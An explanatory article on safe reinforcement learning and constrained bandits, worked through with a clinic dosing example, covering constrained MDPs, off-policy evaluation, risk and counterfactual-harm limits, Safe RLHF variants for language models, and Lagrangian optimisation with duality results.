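# Safe reinforcement learning and constrained bandits when feedback is sparse or confounded

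## Policies, outcomes and past data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting. It takes an action, observes what follows and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to improve later outcomes. When the actions are drug doses or steering commands, the system can do harm both while it is learning and after it has settled on a rule. Safe reinforcement learning limits that harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints in both training and deployment. Constrained bandits are the simplest problems of this kind, in which the learner makes the same sort of choice repeatedly and no choice affects the situations that come later.

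In the standard versions of these problems, the learner sees a reward and a measure of harm after every action. In practice, feedback is often sparse or confounded. A severe drug reaction may be rare, and it may appear weeks after the dose or never be recorded. Recorded outcomes may also reflect the doctors' reasons for choosing a dose as much as its effect.

### A clinic with two doses

Suppose a clinic treats a stream of patients with one drug and gives each a standard or a high dose. It must keep the rate of severe reactions at or below 5%.

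| Dose | Average benefit | Severe reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 2% |
| High | 0.8 | 8% |

These are the true effects of giving each dose to everyone who comes to the clinic. The learner is given the 5% limit but none of the figures in the table.

The dose is the action. The reward is the benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the clinic wants to maximize. The cost is a separate measure of harm, here 1 if the patient has a severe reaction and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the reaction rate. The context is whatever the clinic knows about a patient before choosing a dose, such as age or kidney function. A policy is a rule that maps the context to an action, or to a probability for each action.

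When a limit applies to an average, the best policy is often random. If the clinic ignores context and gives the high dose with probability q, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.2q and its reaction rate is 0.02 + 0.06q. The rate reaches the 5% limit at q = 0.5, so the best allowed policy is to toss a fair coin for each patient, which gives an average reward of 0.7. Always giving the high dose would break the limit, while always giving the standard dose would keep the reaction rate at 2% but reduce the average reward to 0.6.

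### One decision or many

The clinic faces a bandit problem if each patient comes once and the dose does not affect later patients. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) treats the contextual bandit, the version with context, as the special case in which the next situation depends on neither the action nor the previous situation. He gives clinical trials as one of its uses.

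Now suppose a patient stays for a week and gets a dose every morning. Monday's dose changes the patient's condition on Tuesday, which changes the effect of Tuesday's dose. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states (here the patient's condition each morning), a set of actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the patient's history that is relevant to what happens next. A policy now maps states to actions, and its value is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

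A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each state and action and a limit d on the expected total. As Kushwaha and colleagues write it, following work by Eitan Altman in 1999, the problem is to

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and E denotes the average over everything that chance might do under the policy. Limits can take other forms than this one. What every sequential version shares is that harm is harder to trace, since a reaction on Thursday may be the result of a dose on Tuesday.

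### Learning while treating

An online learner revises its policy as it sees the results of its actions, but it sees only the outcome of the action it took. If a patient gets the high dose and does well, nobody learns how that patient would have done on the standard dose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this bandit feedback. It forces the learner to explore, which means taking actions partly to gain information. A clinic that only ever gives the standard dose will never find out whether the high dose works better. The simplest method is to try each action a fixed number of times and then stay with the one that appears best. Another is to pick an action at random in a small share of cases throughout learning. More efficient methods adjust their exploration to the results so far, which requires a measure of how uncertain each estimate is.

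Confidence bounds measure the uncertainty in an estimated rate. Suppose the clinic has given the high dose to 100 patients and 8 of them had a severe reaction. The standard error of an observed rate p after n patients is about √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.7 percentage points here. Two standard errors either way give an interval from 2.6% to 13.4%, so the dose's true rate might be well within the 5% limit or far above it. After 400 patients and 32 reactions, the interval runs from 5.3% to 10.7%, and the clinic can reasonably conclude that giving everyone the high dose would break the limit. Halving the interval's width took four times as many patients, and 12 more of them had severe reactions than would be expected at a 5% rate.

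Proofs usually need wider intervals than these. Slivkins uses an average plus or minus √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. With T = 1,000 and n = 400, that is about 19 percentage points, too wide to tell 8% from 5%. The interval is this wide because the formula doesn't account for the low variance of rare events, and because it has to hold for every action in every round at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T².

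A learner can use a confidence interval optimistically or pessimistically. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is optimistic because it always takes the action with the highest upper bound on its reward, and that bound can be high either because the action has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it. A learner that judges safety by the upper bound on a cost is pessimistic, because it assumes the worst reaction rate still consistent with the evidence.

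Two totals measure how well the learning goes. Regret is the reward lost relative to the best allowed policy, and violation is the amount by which the learner exceeded the cost limit. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, give definitions that, for a single limit, amount to

regret = Σₜ [ r(π\*) − r(πₜ) ]  and  violation = Σₜ max{ 0, c(πₜ) − limit },

where π\* is the best allowed policy, πₜ is the policy in use in round t, and r and c are now a policy's average reward and cost. Over 100 patients the clinic could score as follows.

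| What the clinic does | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose for everyone | 10 | 0 |
| High dose for everyone | −10 | 3 |
| Fair coin for each patient | 0 | 0 |
| Standard and high dose in turn | 0 | 1.5 |

Regret alone is not enough, because a policy that ignores the limit can beat the best allowed policy and end with negative regret, as in the second row. In the last row, alternating the doses leads to the same expected number of reactions as tossing a coin, but it still violates the limit because the definition uses the probabilities in force in each round before the dose is drawn. Every second patient is certain to get the high dose, which is three points over the limit, and the maximum with zero prevents the rounds in between from offsetting that excess. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same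 idea to sequential problems, adding up the excess at each step and giving no credit for steps below the limit.

A learner that starts with no information cannot be guaranteed to have both zero regret and zero constraint violation. The usual aim is for regret, and violation too where the setting tolerates it, to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. Bollini and colleagues prove upper bounds of order √T for both, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many rounds raises the bounds roughly tenfold. They also point out that the first rounds are the most critical, because the learner does not yet have any information for choosing a safe strategy.

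### Learning from a record

Many institutions would not let a learner experiment, but they do have records. Offline learning tries to get a better policy from those records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the use of previously collected data without any further collection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as attractive where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. However, the learner cannot try anything the records leave out.

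The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, and the target policy is the one to be assessed or deployed. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's performance from the behaviour policy's data. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ask, in clinical terms, how the new policy would have performed on patients who were never treated under it.

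The average reaction rate in past data measures the policy that was in use when the data were collected. Suppose a clinic used to give the high dose at random with probability 0.2 and the standard dose otherwise, and that its 1,000 records match the true reaction rates exactly. There are 16 reactions among 800 standard doses and 16 among 200 high doses, an overall rate of 3.2%. A policy that gives the high dose more often will cause more reactions, so this average underestimates its rate because high doses make up too small a share of the records.

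Importance weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring, corrects the proportions. Each record counts in proportion to how much more, or less, often the target policy would have taken the recorded action:

estimated value of π = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / β(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, and xᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the context, action and reward in record i. The target policy chooses action a in context x with probability π(a | x), and the behaviour policy chooses it with probability β(a | x). Replacing the reward with the cost gives an estimate of harm. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

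For the fair-coin policy the calculation runs as follows.

| Dose | Reactions | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 10 |
| High | 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 40 |

The weighted reactions add up to 50 in 1,000 patients, or 5%, which is the true rate under the coin-flip policy. For a policy that gives everyone the high dose, the weights are 0 for low-dose patients and 5 for high-dose patients, and the estimate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. So past data with a reaction rate of 3.2% can correctly show that a proposed policy is unsafe.

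The method works because dividing by β(a | x) corrects for how often the old policy chose each dose. Dose a appears in the record with probability β(a | x) and is weighted by π(a | x)/β(a | x), so on average it contributes with probability π(a | x), as it would under the target policy. In this example, one could instead have calculated a rate for each dose and averaged the two. The weights become necessary when the old probabilities differ between patients, for instance because doctors gave the high dose mainly to young people. In a Markov decision process, the weight of a patient's whole course of treatment is the product of the ratios at every step, so ten steps with a ratio of 2 already give a weight of 1,024.

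Large weights make estimates less reliable. For policies that pick one action in each context, Slivkins gives an error bound proportional to √(1/(p₀n)), where n is the number of records and p₀ is the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gave to any action. If p₀ falls from 0.2 to 0.002, the clinic needs a hundred times as many records for the same guarantee. An alternative is to fit a model that predicts the outcome of each action, then use its predictions to score the target policy. This avoids the weights, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on the model's. "Doubly robust" estimators combine the two approaches.

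Importance weighting also needs the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. A website can log them automatically, though Slivkins warns that such logging often goes wrong, for example when a later rule overrides the chosen action and the log records only the final action. Doctors do not write down the probability with which they chose a dose, so an analyst has to estimate it from the recorded contexts and actions.

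Estimates from past data can fail in three ways, even when the analyst is careful. First, there may be too little data. If the clinic had given the high dose with probability 0.01, 1,000 records would include about ten high doses, and a single reaction among them would add ten percentage points to the estimated rate for an all-high policy. Almost half of all such data sets would show no reaction at all. Second, there may be no data for some actions. If the old policy never gave a dose to a certain kind of patient, no weight can make up for the missing records. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) therefore proves the estimator unbiased only where the old policy could have taken every action that the new one might take. Third, a hidden common cause may affect both the dose and the outcome. For example, doctors may reserve the high dose for patients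 who look robust and not record that impression. The reaction rate among those patients is then lower than the rate the same dose would cause in everyone.

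## What a safety constraint can require

The clinic's limit has so far applied to an average, requiring that no more than 5% of patients have severe reactions. A regulator could instead limit the chance of any reaction at all, the number of reactions in an unusually bad month, or the risk to each patient who gets a dose. A policy can meet one of these requirements and break another.

### Five forms of limit

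In the formulas below, C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) is the total cost of a series of decisions, π₀ is a baseline policy, and d, dₜ and δ are limits that somebody has to choose.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d |
| Probability of any violation | P(sₜ is unsafe for at least one t) ≤ δ |
| Tail of the cost distribution | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d |
| Cost at every step | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t, or P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |
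| No worse than a baseline | reward(π) ≥ reward(π₀), or cost(π) ≤ cost(π₀), or both |

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular forms of constraint. One reason is that a reward plus a multiple of a cost has the same mathematical structure as a reward alone, so standard algorithms can handle the combination.

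CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1.

Here Q(q) is a quantile, the level that the total cost stays at or below with probability q. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats CVaR as one of a family of risk measures that are weighted averages of the quantiles. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, while CVaR puts all the weight on the highest quantiles.

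Suppose the clinic sees 20 patients. It can toss a fair coin separately for each patient, or toss it once and give the whole group the same dose.

| Policy | Expected reactions | Chance of at least one | Average in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose for everyone | 0.4 | 33% | 1.7 |
| A coin for each patient | 1.0 | 64% | 2.9 |
| One coin for the group | 1.0 | 57% | 3.5 |
| High dose for everyone | 1.6 | 81% | 3.9 |

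Both coin policies have an average benefit of 0.7 and an average reaction rate of exactly 5%, which meets the expected-cost limit. With separate coins, the chance of at least one reaction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With the group coin, that chance is lower because reactions cluster in the groups that get the high dose, but this clustering also makes the bad cases worse. The group coin is therefore better under a limit on the chance of any reaction, while separate coins are better under a CVaR limit. None of the four policies could keep the chance of any reaction below 5%.

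Whether a limit at every step is met depends on when one measures the risk. Before the coin lands, each patient faces a 5% risk, which satisfies a limit on the expected cost. Afterwards, the patients with the high dose face 8%. Wachi and colleagues define the cost as a function of the state and the action, so the high dose always has a cost of 0.08, and a 5% limit that must hold with certainty rules it out. The clinic then has to give everyone the standard dose, with an average benefit of 0.6. If the cost were instead the reaction itself, recorded as 0 or 1, even the standard dose would fail, because 2% of patients react to it. Requiring certainty is workable only for quantities that the choice of action can control, such as an estimated risk or a vehicle's speed.

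A baseline requirement avoids having to set a number for acceptable harm, but it permits as much harm as the baseline causes. The clinic's old policy gave the high dose to 20% of patients, for an average benefit of 0.64 and a 3.2% reaction rate. The coin flip has a higher average benefit but does more harm. If the old policy had given everyone the high dose, a new policy with a 7% reaction rate would have counted as safe. The requirement suits offline learning because the records describe the baseline directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) describes an offline algorithm that guarantees a safe improvement over a reference policy even when the data have only partial coverage.

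### Which forms convert into others

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, not including CVaR or the baseline requirement. One formulation converts exactly into another if every limit in the first has a matching limit in the second that allows the same set of policies. For example, a limit on expected visits to unsafe states is a limit on expected total cost where each visit to an unsafe state costs 1 and every other visit costs 0.

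A limit on a total also converts into limits at every step. The method is to keep track of the unspent budget,

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ, starting from η₀ = d.

Suppose a patient may accumulate at most 10 units of toxicity in a week, without discounting. If Monday's and Tuesday's doses use up 4, the limit for Wednesday is 6. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within 10 exactly when no day's cost exceeds what is left. Wachi and colleagues use this to turn a limit on the expected total into a limit on the expected cost at each step, and a total limit that must hold with certainty into step limits that must hold with certainty. These step limits depend on the costs so far, so a regulator could not fix them in advance, and the learner has to include the remaining budget in the state.

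The survey gives only a conservative approximation for limits on the probability of any violation. Every policy the approximation allows is safe by the original standard, but it also excludes some safe policies. The probability of at least one bad event is never greater than the expected number of bad events, so limiting the expected number is sufficient, though it can sacrifice much of the benefit. If the clinic wanted at most a 50% chance of any reaction among 20 patients, it could give each of them the high dose with probability 0.23. Limiting the expected number of reactions to 0.5 cuts that probability to 0.08 and loses about two-thirds of the possible gain in benefit.

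The survey gives no way to convert between limits on expected values and limits that hold with certainty. According to the survey, the second kind, which is stricter, should bring more safety and usually less reward, and the choice between them depends on the application.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Any of these limits can apply to the final policy alone or to every decision made while learning it. A limit on the final policy alone does not count harm done during learning, such as the 12 extra reactions among the clinic's first 400 high doses.

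In their survey, Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by this distinction. Those that limit a total cost usually aim for safety after learning has converged. Those that limit the cost at every step typically try to guarantee safety during training too. Constraints enforced at every round need some safe action to start from. The survey's table lists several of the best-known methods, including constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, as having no theoretical guarantee at either stage. The survey classes offline algorithms as safe during training because they do not act on anyone while they learn. For the clinic, that would shift all the risk to the first day it uses the new policy.

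### Averages over prompts in language models

The coin-flip problem also arises when fine-tuning a language model, with the prompt in place of the patient and the response in place of the dose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training shifts the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. A single reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two can conflict. For example, a refusal is harmless but often unhelpful.

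Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Their annotators ranked responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness independently, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these labels the team trained a reward model and a cost model, with cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. They first wrote the goal as a limit on every response,

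C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model might give.

Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, so they replaced it with a limit on the average cost over prompts and responses. The developer can make the limit stricter by adding a constant to that average.

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. The size of the offset also has little meaning outside the cost model, because an extremely polite refusal to one prompt does not help a person harmed by the answer to the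 other.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces the cost C(x, y) with max{C(x, y), 0} before averaging, the same truncation that prevents safe rounds from cancelling unsafe ones in the definition of violation. If the average truncated cost is zero, the probability of a response with positive cost is also zero. In each training batch, RePO trains only for helpfulness on safe responses, and combines helpfulness with a penalty on cost for unsafe ones. The weight of the penalty grows as long as unsafe responses keep appearing, up to a fixed cap.

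Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models and measured the share of safe responses separately with the cost model and with GPT-4o as a judge.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
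| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on every measure. The training logs show the mechanism. When the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, Safe RLHF still left about a third of each batch unsafe at the end of training, while RePO left only a few unsafe responses. The GPT-4o figures deserve more weight than the others, which come from the same cost model that RePO trained against. By the GPT-4o figures, more than a quarter of RePO's answers remained unsafe, on test prompts mostly designed to provoke harmful answers. RePO therefore targets a limit on every response but does not achieve it. The Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, so training differences other than the truncation may have contributed to the result. For Llama, Peng and colleagues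 trained both versions themselves.

Other successors to Safe RLHF address different weaknesses. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds one, but only for the average cost, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, every quantile would be no higher than the reference model's, which would rule out lowering the average while worsening the tail. They train with a looser constraint, which requires the improvements summed across quantiles to reach a threshold, without subtracting for quantiles where the new model is worse. The distribution also pools all prompts, so it could stay the same while the model became safer on some prompts and less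 safe on others.

### Harm to individuals

All the limits so far apply to costs that a policy produces. They do not compare a patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by that comparison. Let Yₜ(a) be the outcome a patient would have at step t under action a, with larger values better, and let a′ be a reference action such as the milder treatment. The harm rate among patients in state x is

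HR(x; a, a′) = P( Yₜ(a) < Yₜ(a′) | Xₜ = x ),

where Xₜ is the patient's state at step t. This is the share of such patients who do worse under a than they would have done under a′. The outcomes Yₜ(a) and Yₜ(a′) are called potential outcomes, and only one of them ever becomes real.

Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with four patients who each choose between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome across the four patients, 30, but an average harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29, with a harm rate of 1/4.

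In the example, we know all the potential outcomes. Real data never contain both outcomes for the same patient, even in a perfect randomised trial. Suppose each patient in the clinic either responds to treatment or does not, and 60% respond to the standard dose and 80% to the high dose. Two very different populations would produce those results.

| Patients who respond to | Population A | Population B |
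|---|---|---|
| Either dose | 60% | 40% |
| The high dose only | 20% | 40% |
| The standard dose only | 0% | 20% |
| Neither dose | 20% | 0% |

Switching to the high dose would make no patient in population A lose their response, but one in five in population B would. A trial of any size would find response rates of 60% and 80% in both populations, because randomisation makes the two treatment groups comparable but doesn't show how each patient's two potential outcomes are related. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) makes the same point about the probability that a treatment benefits a patient, and describes it as commonly misunderstood.

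Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data identify the fraction harmed only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded features has the same outcome under one of the treatments. What the data do give is a range. With μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) as the rates of good outcomes under the old and the new treatment among patients with features x, the tightest possible bounds are

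E[ max{ μ₀(x) − μ₁(x), 0 } ] ≤ fraction harmed ≤ E[ min{ μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x) } ].

For the response to treatment, this gives a range of 0% to 20%. For severe reactions, a good outcome means having none, and the rates are 98% and 92%. The range is then 6% to 8%, much narrower because reactions are rare. Recorded features can narrow the ranges further. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into equal halves. In one half, everyone responds to either dose. In the other, 20% respond to the standard dose and 60% to the high one. The overall response rates are still 60% and 80%, but the largest share of patients that a switch could harm falls from 20% to 10%.

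The problem applies to the average effect on the worst-affected patients, which Kallus calls a CVaR. It does not apply to the CVaR of total cost, which needs very different evidence. That CVaR depends only on the outcomes under one policy, so it can be estimated from a trial of that policy.

Li and colleagues get a single number instead of a range by adding an assumption. They use a copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one, with an assumed correlation ρ between the potential outcomes. With a Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

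HR = Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ ),  where σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Here r is the average outcome of each action, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the average benefit in the clinic is 0.6 under the low dose and 0.8 under the high dose, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. If ρ is 1, patients rank in the same order under both doses, and the high dose harms nobody. The harm rate is 2.3% at ρ = 0.5, 7.9% at ρ = 0 and 15.9% at ρ = −1. No data from the trial could distinguish between these values, and Li and colleagues recommend varying ρ to see how much the conclusions change.

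Their algorithm estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision, subtracts β times that rate from the outcome, and learns a policy offline from the adjusted outcomes. The weight β sets how much outcome the policy gives up to avoid harm. They also show that, for a suitable cap on the total harm rate, the learned policy maximises the outcome subject to that cap, so individual harm can be treated as another cost in a CMDP.

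In a simulation with linear dynamics, a policy that ignored harm had a discounted outcome of 2.304 and an average harm, measured as the size of the loss, of 0.126. With a penalty of β = 0.1, harm fell to 0.070 and the outcome only to 2.264. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 left harm at 0.043 but lowered the outcome from 1.712 to 0.981, well below the 1.548 of a policy that chose at random. In a nonlinear simulation, β = 0.9 reduced harm from 0.096 to 0.035 and the outcome from 3.780 to 3.380. Both simulations assumed ρ = 1.

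Li and colleagues also used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients measured monthly for 60 months. They grouped the drug combinations into four actions and took one as the reference.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Ignoring harm | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.095 | 6.5% |
| β = 3, ρ = 1 | 5.701 | 13.0% |
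| β = 7, ρ = 1 | 5.066 | 7.7% |

Depending on the settings, the penalised policies in the table cut the estimated harm rate by half to three-quarters and lowered the outcome by 6% to 16%. These are off-policy estimates for synthetic patients and assume that no hidden confounders affect the choice of treatment. The harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is 26.8% at every value of ρ that Li and colleagues tried, although by their own formula a fixed policy's harm rate should change with ρ. The results therefore show that the learned policies do not depend heavily on the assumed correlation, but they do not show how much the harm rates would change with it.

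## Optimising a policy under a limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can represent individual harm and several of the other limits above as costs, so it matters how well algorithms can solve CMDPs. The problem is easiest when the learner sees the cost after every step. If there are also few states and the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the best policy exactly.

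### A linear program over visits

A policy's expected total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure is a table of these frequencies:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

This is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. Moving the average inside the sum over time gives

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

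where the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. The same holds for the cost. Both totals are linear in x, although neither is linear in the policy's own probabilities, because a different dose on Monday changes how often each state occurs on Tuesday.

Some tables of numbers do not correspond to any policy. The visits to each state have to equal the arrivals there:

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

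where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over every earlier state s′ and action a′. Suppose the high dose leaves half of the patients frail and the standard dose leaves none. If 40% of patients get the high dose on Monday, then 20% are frail on Tuesday, whatever the clinic gives them that day.

The CMDP is now a linear program. The clinic chooses non-negative numbers x(s, a) to maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d and the arrival equations. It then computes the policy as π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the version for episodes of fixed length and credits the approach to Eitan Altman. With a single state and one decision per patient, x is the share of patients on each dose. The program is then to maximise 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ subject to 0.02x₁ + 0.08x₂ ≤ 0.05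 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the solution puts half the patients on each dose.

A solvable linear program of this kind always has a best solution at a corner of the region it allows. Without a cost limit, the corners are policies that take one fixed action in each state, so an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that isn't random. A cost limit cuts through the region and creates new corners between the old ones, and the coin flip is one of them. A corner has at most as many non-zero entries as there are arrival equations and cost limits together. Every state that the policy visits has at least one non-zero entry, so with m limits there is a best policy that randomises in at most m states. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomising with having several constraints, but the clinic's coin flip arises with only one.

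As Efroni and colleagues point out, the constraint may also break the usual method of planning, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state separately. A policy can take a risky action in one state only if its actions in the other states leave enough of the limit unused. The linear program handles all states together, but it needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which rules it out for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings.

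### A price on harm

Most practical algorithms put a price on harm instead. The Lagrangian subtracts from the reward a multiplier λ ≥ 0 times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ),

where J and J_C are the policy's expected total reward and cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc.

In the clinic, the standard dose is then worth 0.6 − 0.02λ and the high dose 0.8 − 0.08λ. They tie at λ = 0.2/0.06, or about 3.33. Below that value the best policy gives everyone the high dose, and above it the standard dose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar all-or-nothing behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay within a safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1 the robot incurred very high costs, and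 with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. Allowed policies have J_C(π) ≤ d, so for them L is at least as large as the reward, and g(λ) can never be lower than the best allowed reward. The dual problem is to choose λ to make this upper bound as low as possible. For the clinic, g(λ) is the larger of 0.6 + 0.03λ and 0.8 − 0.03λ. At λ = 3.33 it reaches its lowest value, 0.7, which equals the coin flip's benefit. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best benefit rises as the limit is relaxed, so moving the limit from 5% to 6% would raise the best benefit by 0.033.

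Algorithms search for the price by alternating two steps. They improve the policy at the current price, then adjust the price according to the excess cost:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) },

where η is a step size. Suppose the clinic starts at λ = 0 with η = 10, knows each dose's true reaction rate, and always picks the better dose at the current price.

| Round | Multiplier | Dose | Reaction rate | Average rate so far |
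|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | High | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 3.3 | High | 8% | 8% |
| 13 | 3.6 | Standard | 2% | 7.5% |
| 14 | 3.3 | High | 8% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3.3 | High | 8% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | High | 8% | 5.04% |

From round 13 on, the algorithm changes dose every round. The average rate approaches 5%, but the latest policy always has a rate of 8% or 2%. A smaller step size does not stop the alternation. With η = 1, the algorithm uses the high dose for the first 112 rounds and then alternates as before.

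One remedy is to store the policies and draw one at random for each patient. After the first twelve rounds, half of the stored policies give the high dose, so each patient has a 50% chance of receiving it. This meets the limit, even though the last policy alone would break it. In a sequential problem, the policy drawn for a patient determines every treatment decision for that patient. This averages the policies' occupancy measures, and therefore their reward and cost. Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average their reward and cost in this way, and storing every network from a long training run is impractical.

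Neural-network policies usually change gradually, so the switching becomes a gradual oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain why in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it rises while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too high, so the cost keeps falling until the multiplier has come down and the cycle starts again. They saw such oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

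### What the zero duality gap leaves out

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of g and the best allowed reward, and in the clinic example it is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for every CMDP that has bounded rewards and costs and satisfies Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet every limit with room to spare. In the clinic, the standard dose satisfies this condition with a margin of three percentage points.

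The proof uses occupancy measures. Any weighted average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, and its reward and cost are the same weighted averages of their rewards and costs. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero. In the clinic, the best benefit rises in a straight line from 0.6 at a 2% limit to 0.8 at an 8% limit. If the clinic could only use fixed rules, the benefit would stay at 0.6 until the limit reached 8% and then jump to 0.8. At a 5% limit, the dual value would still be 0.7, so the gap would be 0.1.

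The theorem covers all random policies, but a given neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues extend the result to networks that can come within ε of any policy in every state. The gap is then at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which equals 100ε when γ = 0.99. They concede that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If the dose were continuous, such a network could not put half of its probability on each of two separate doses.

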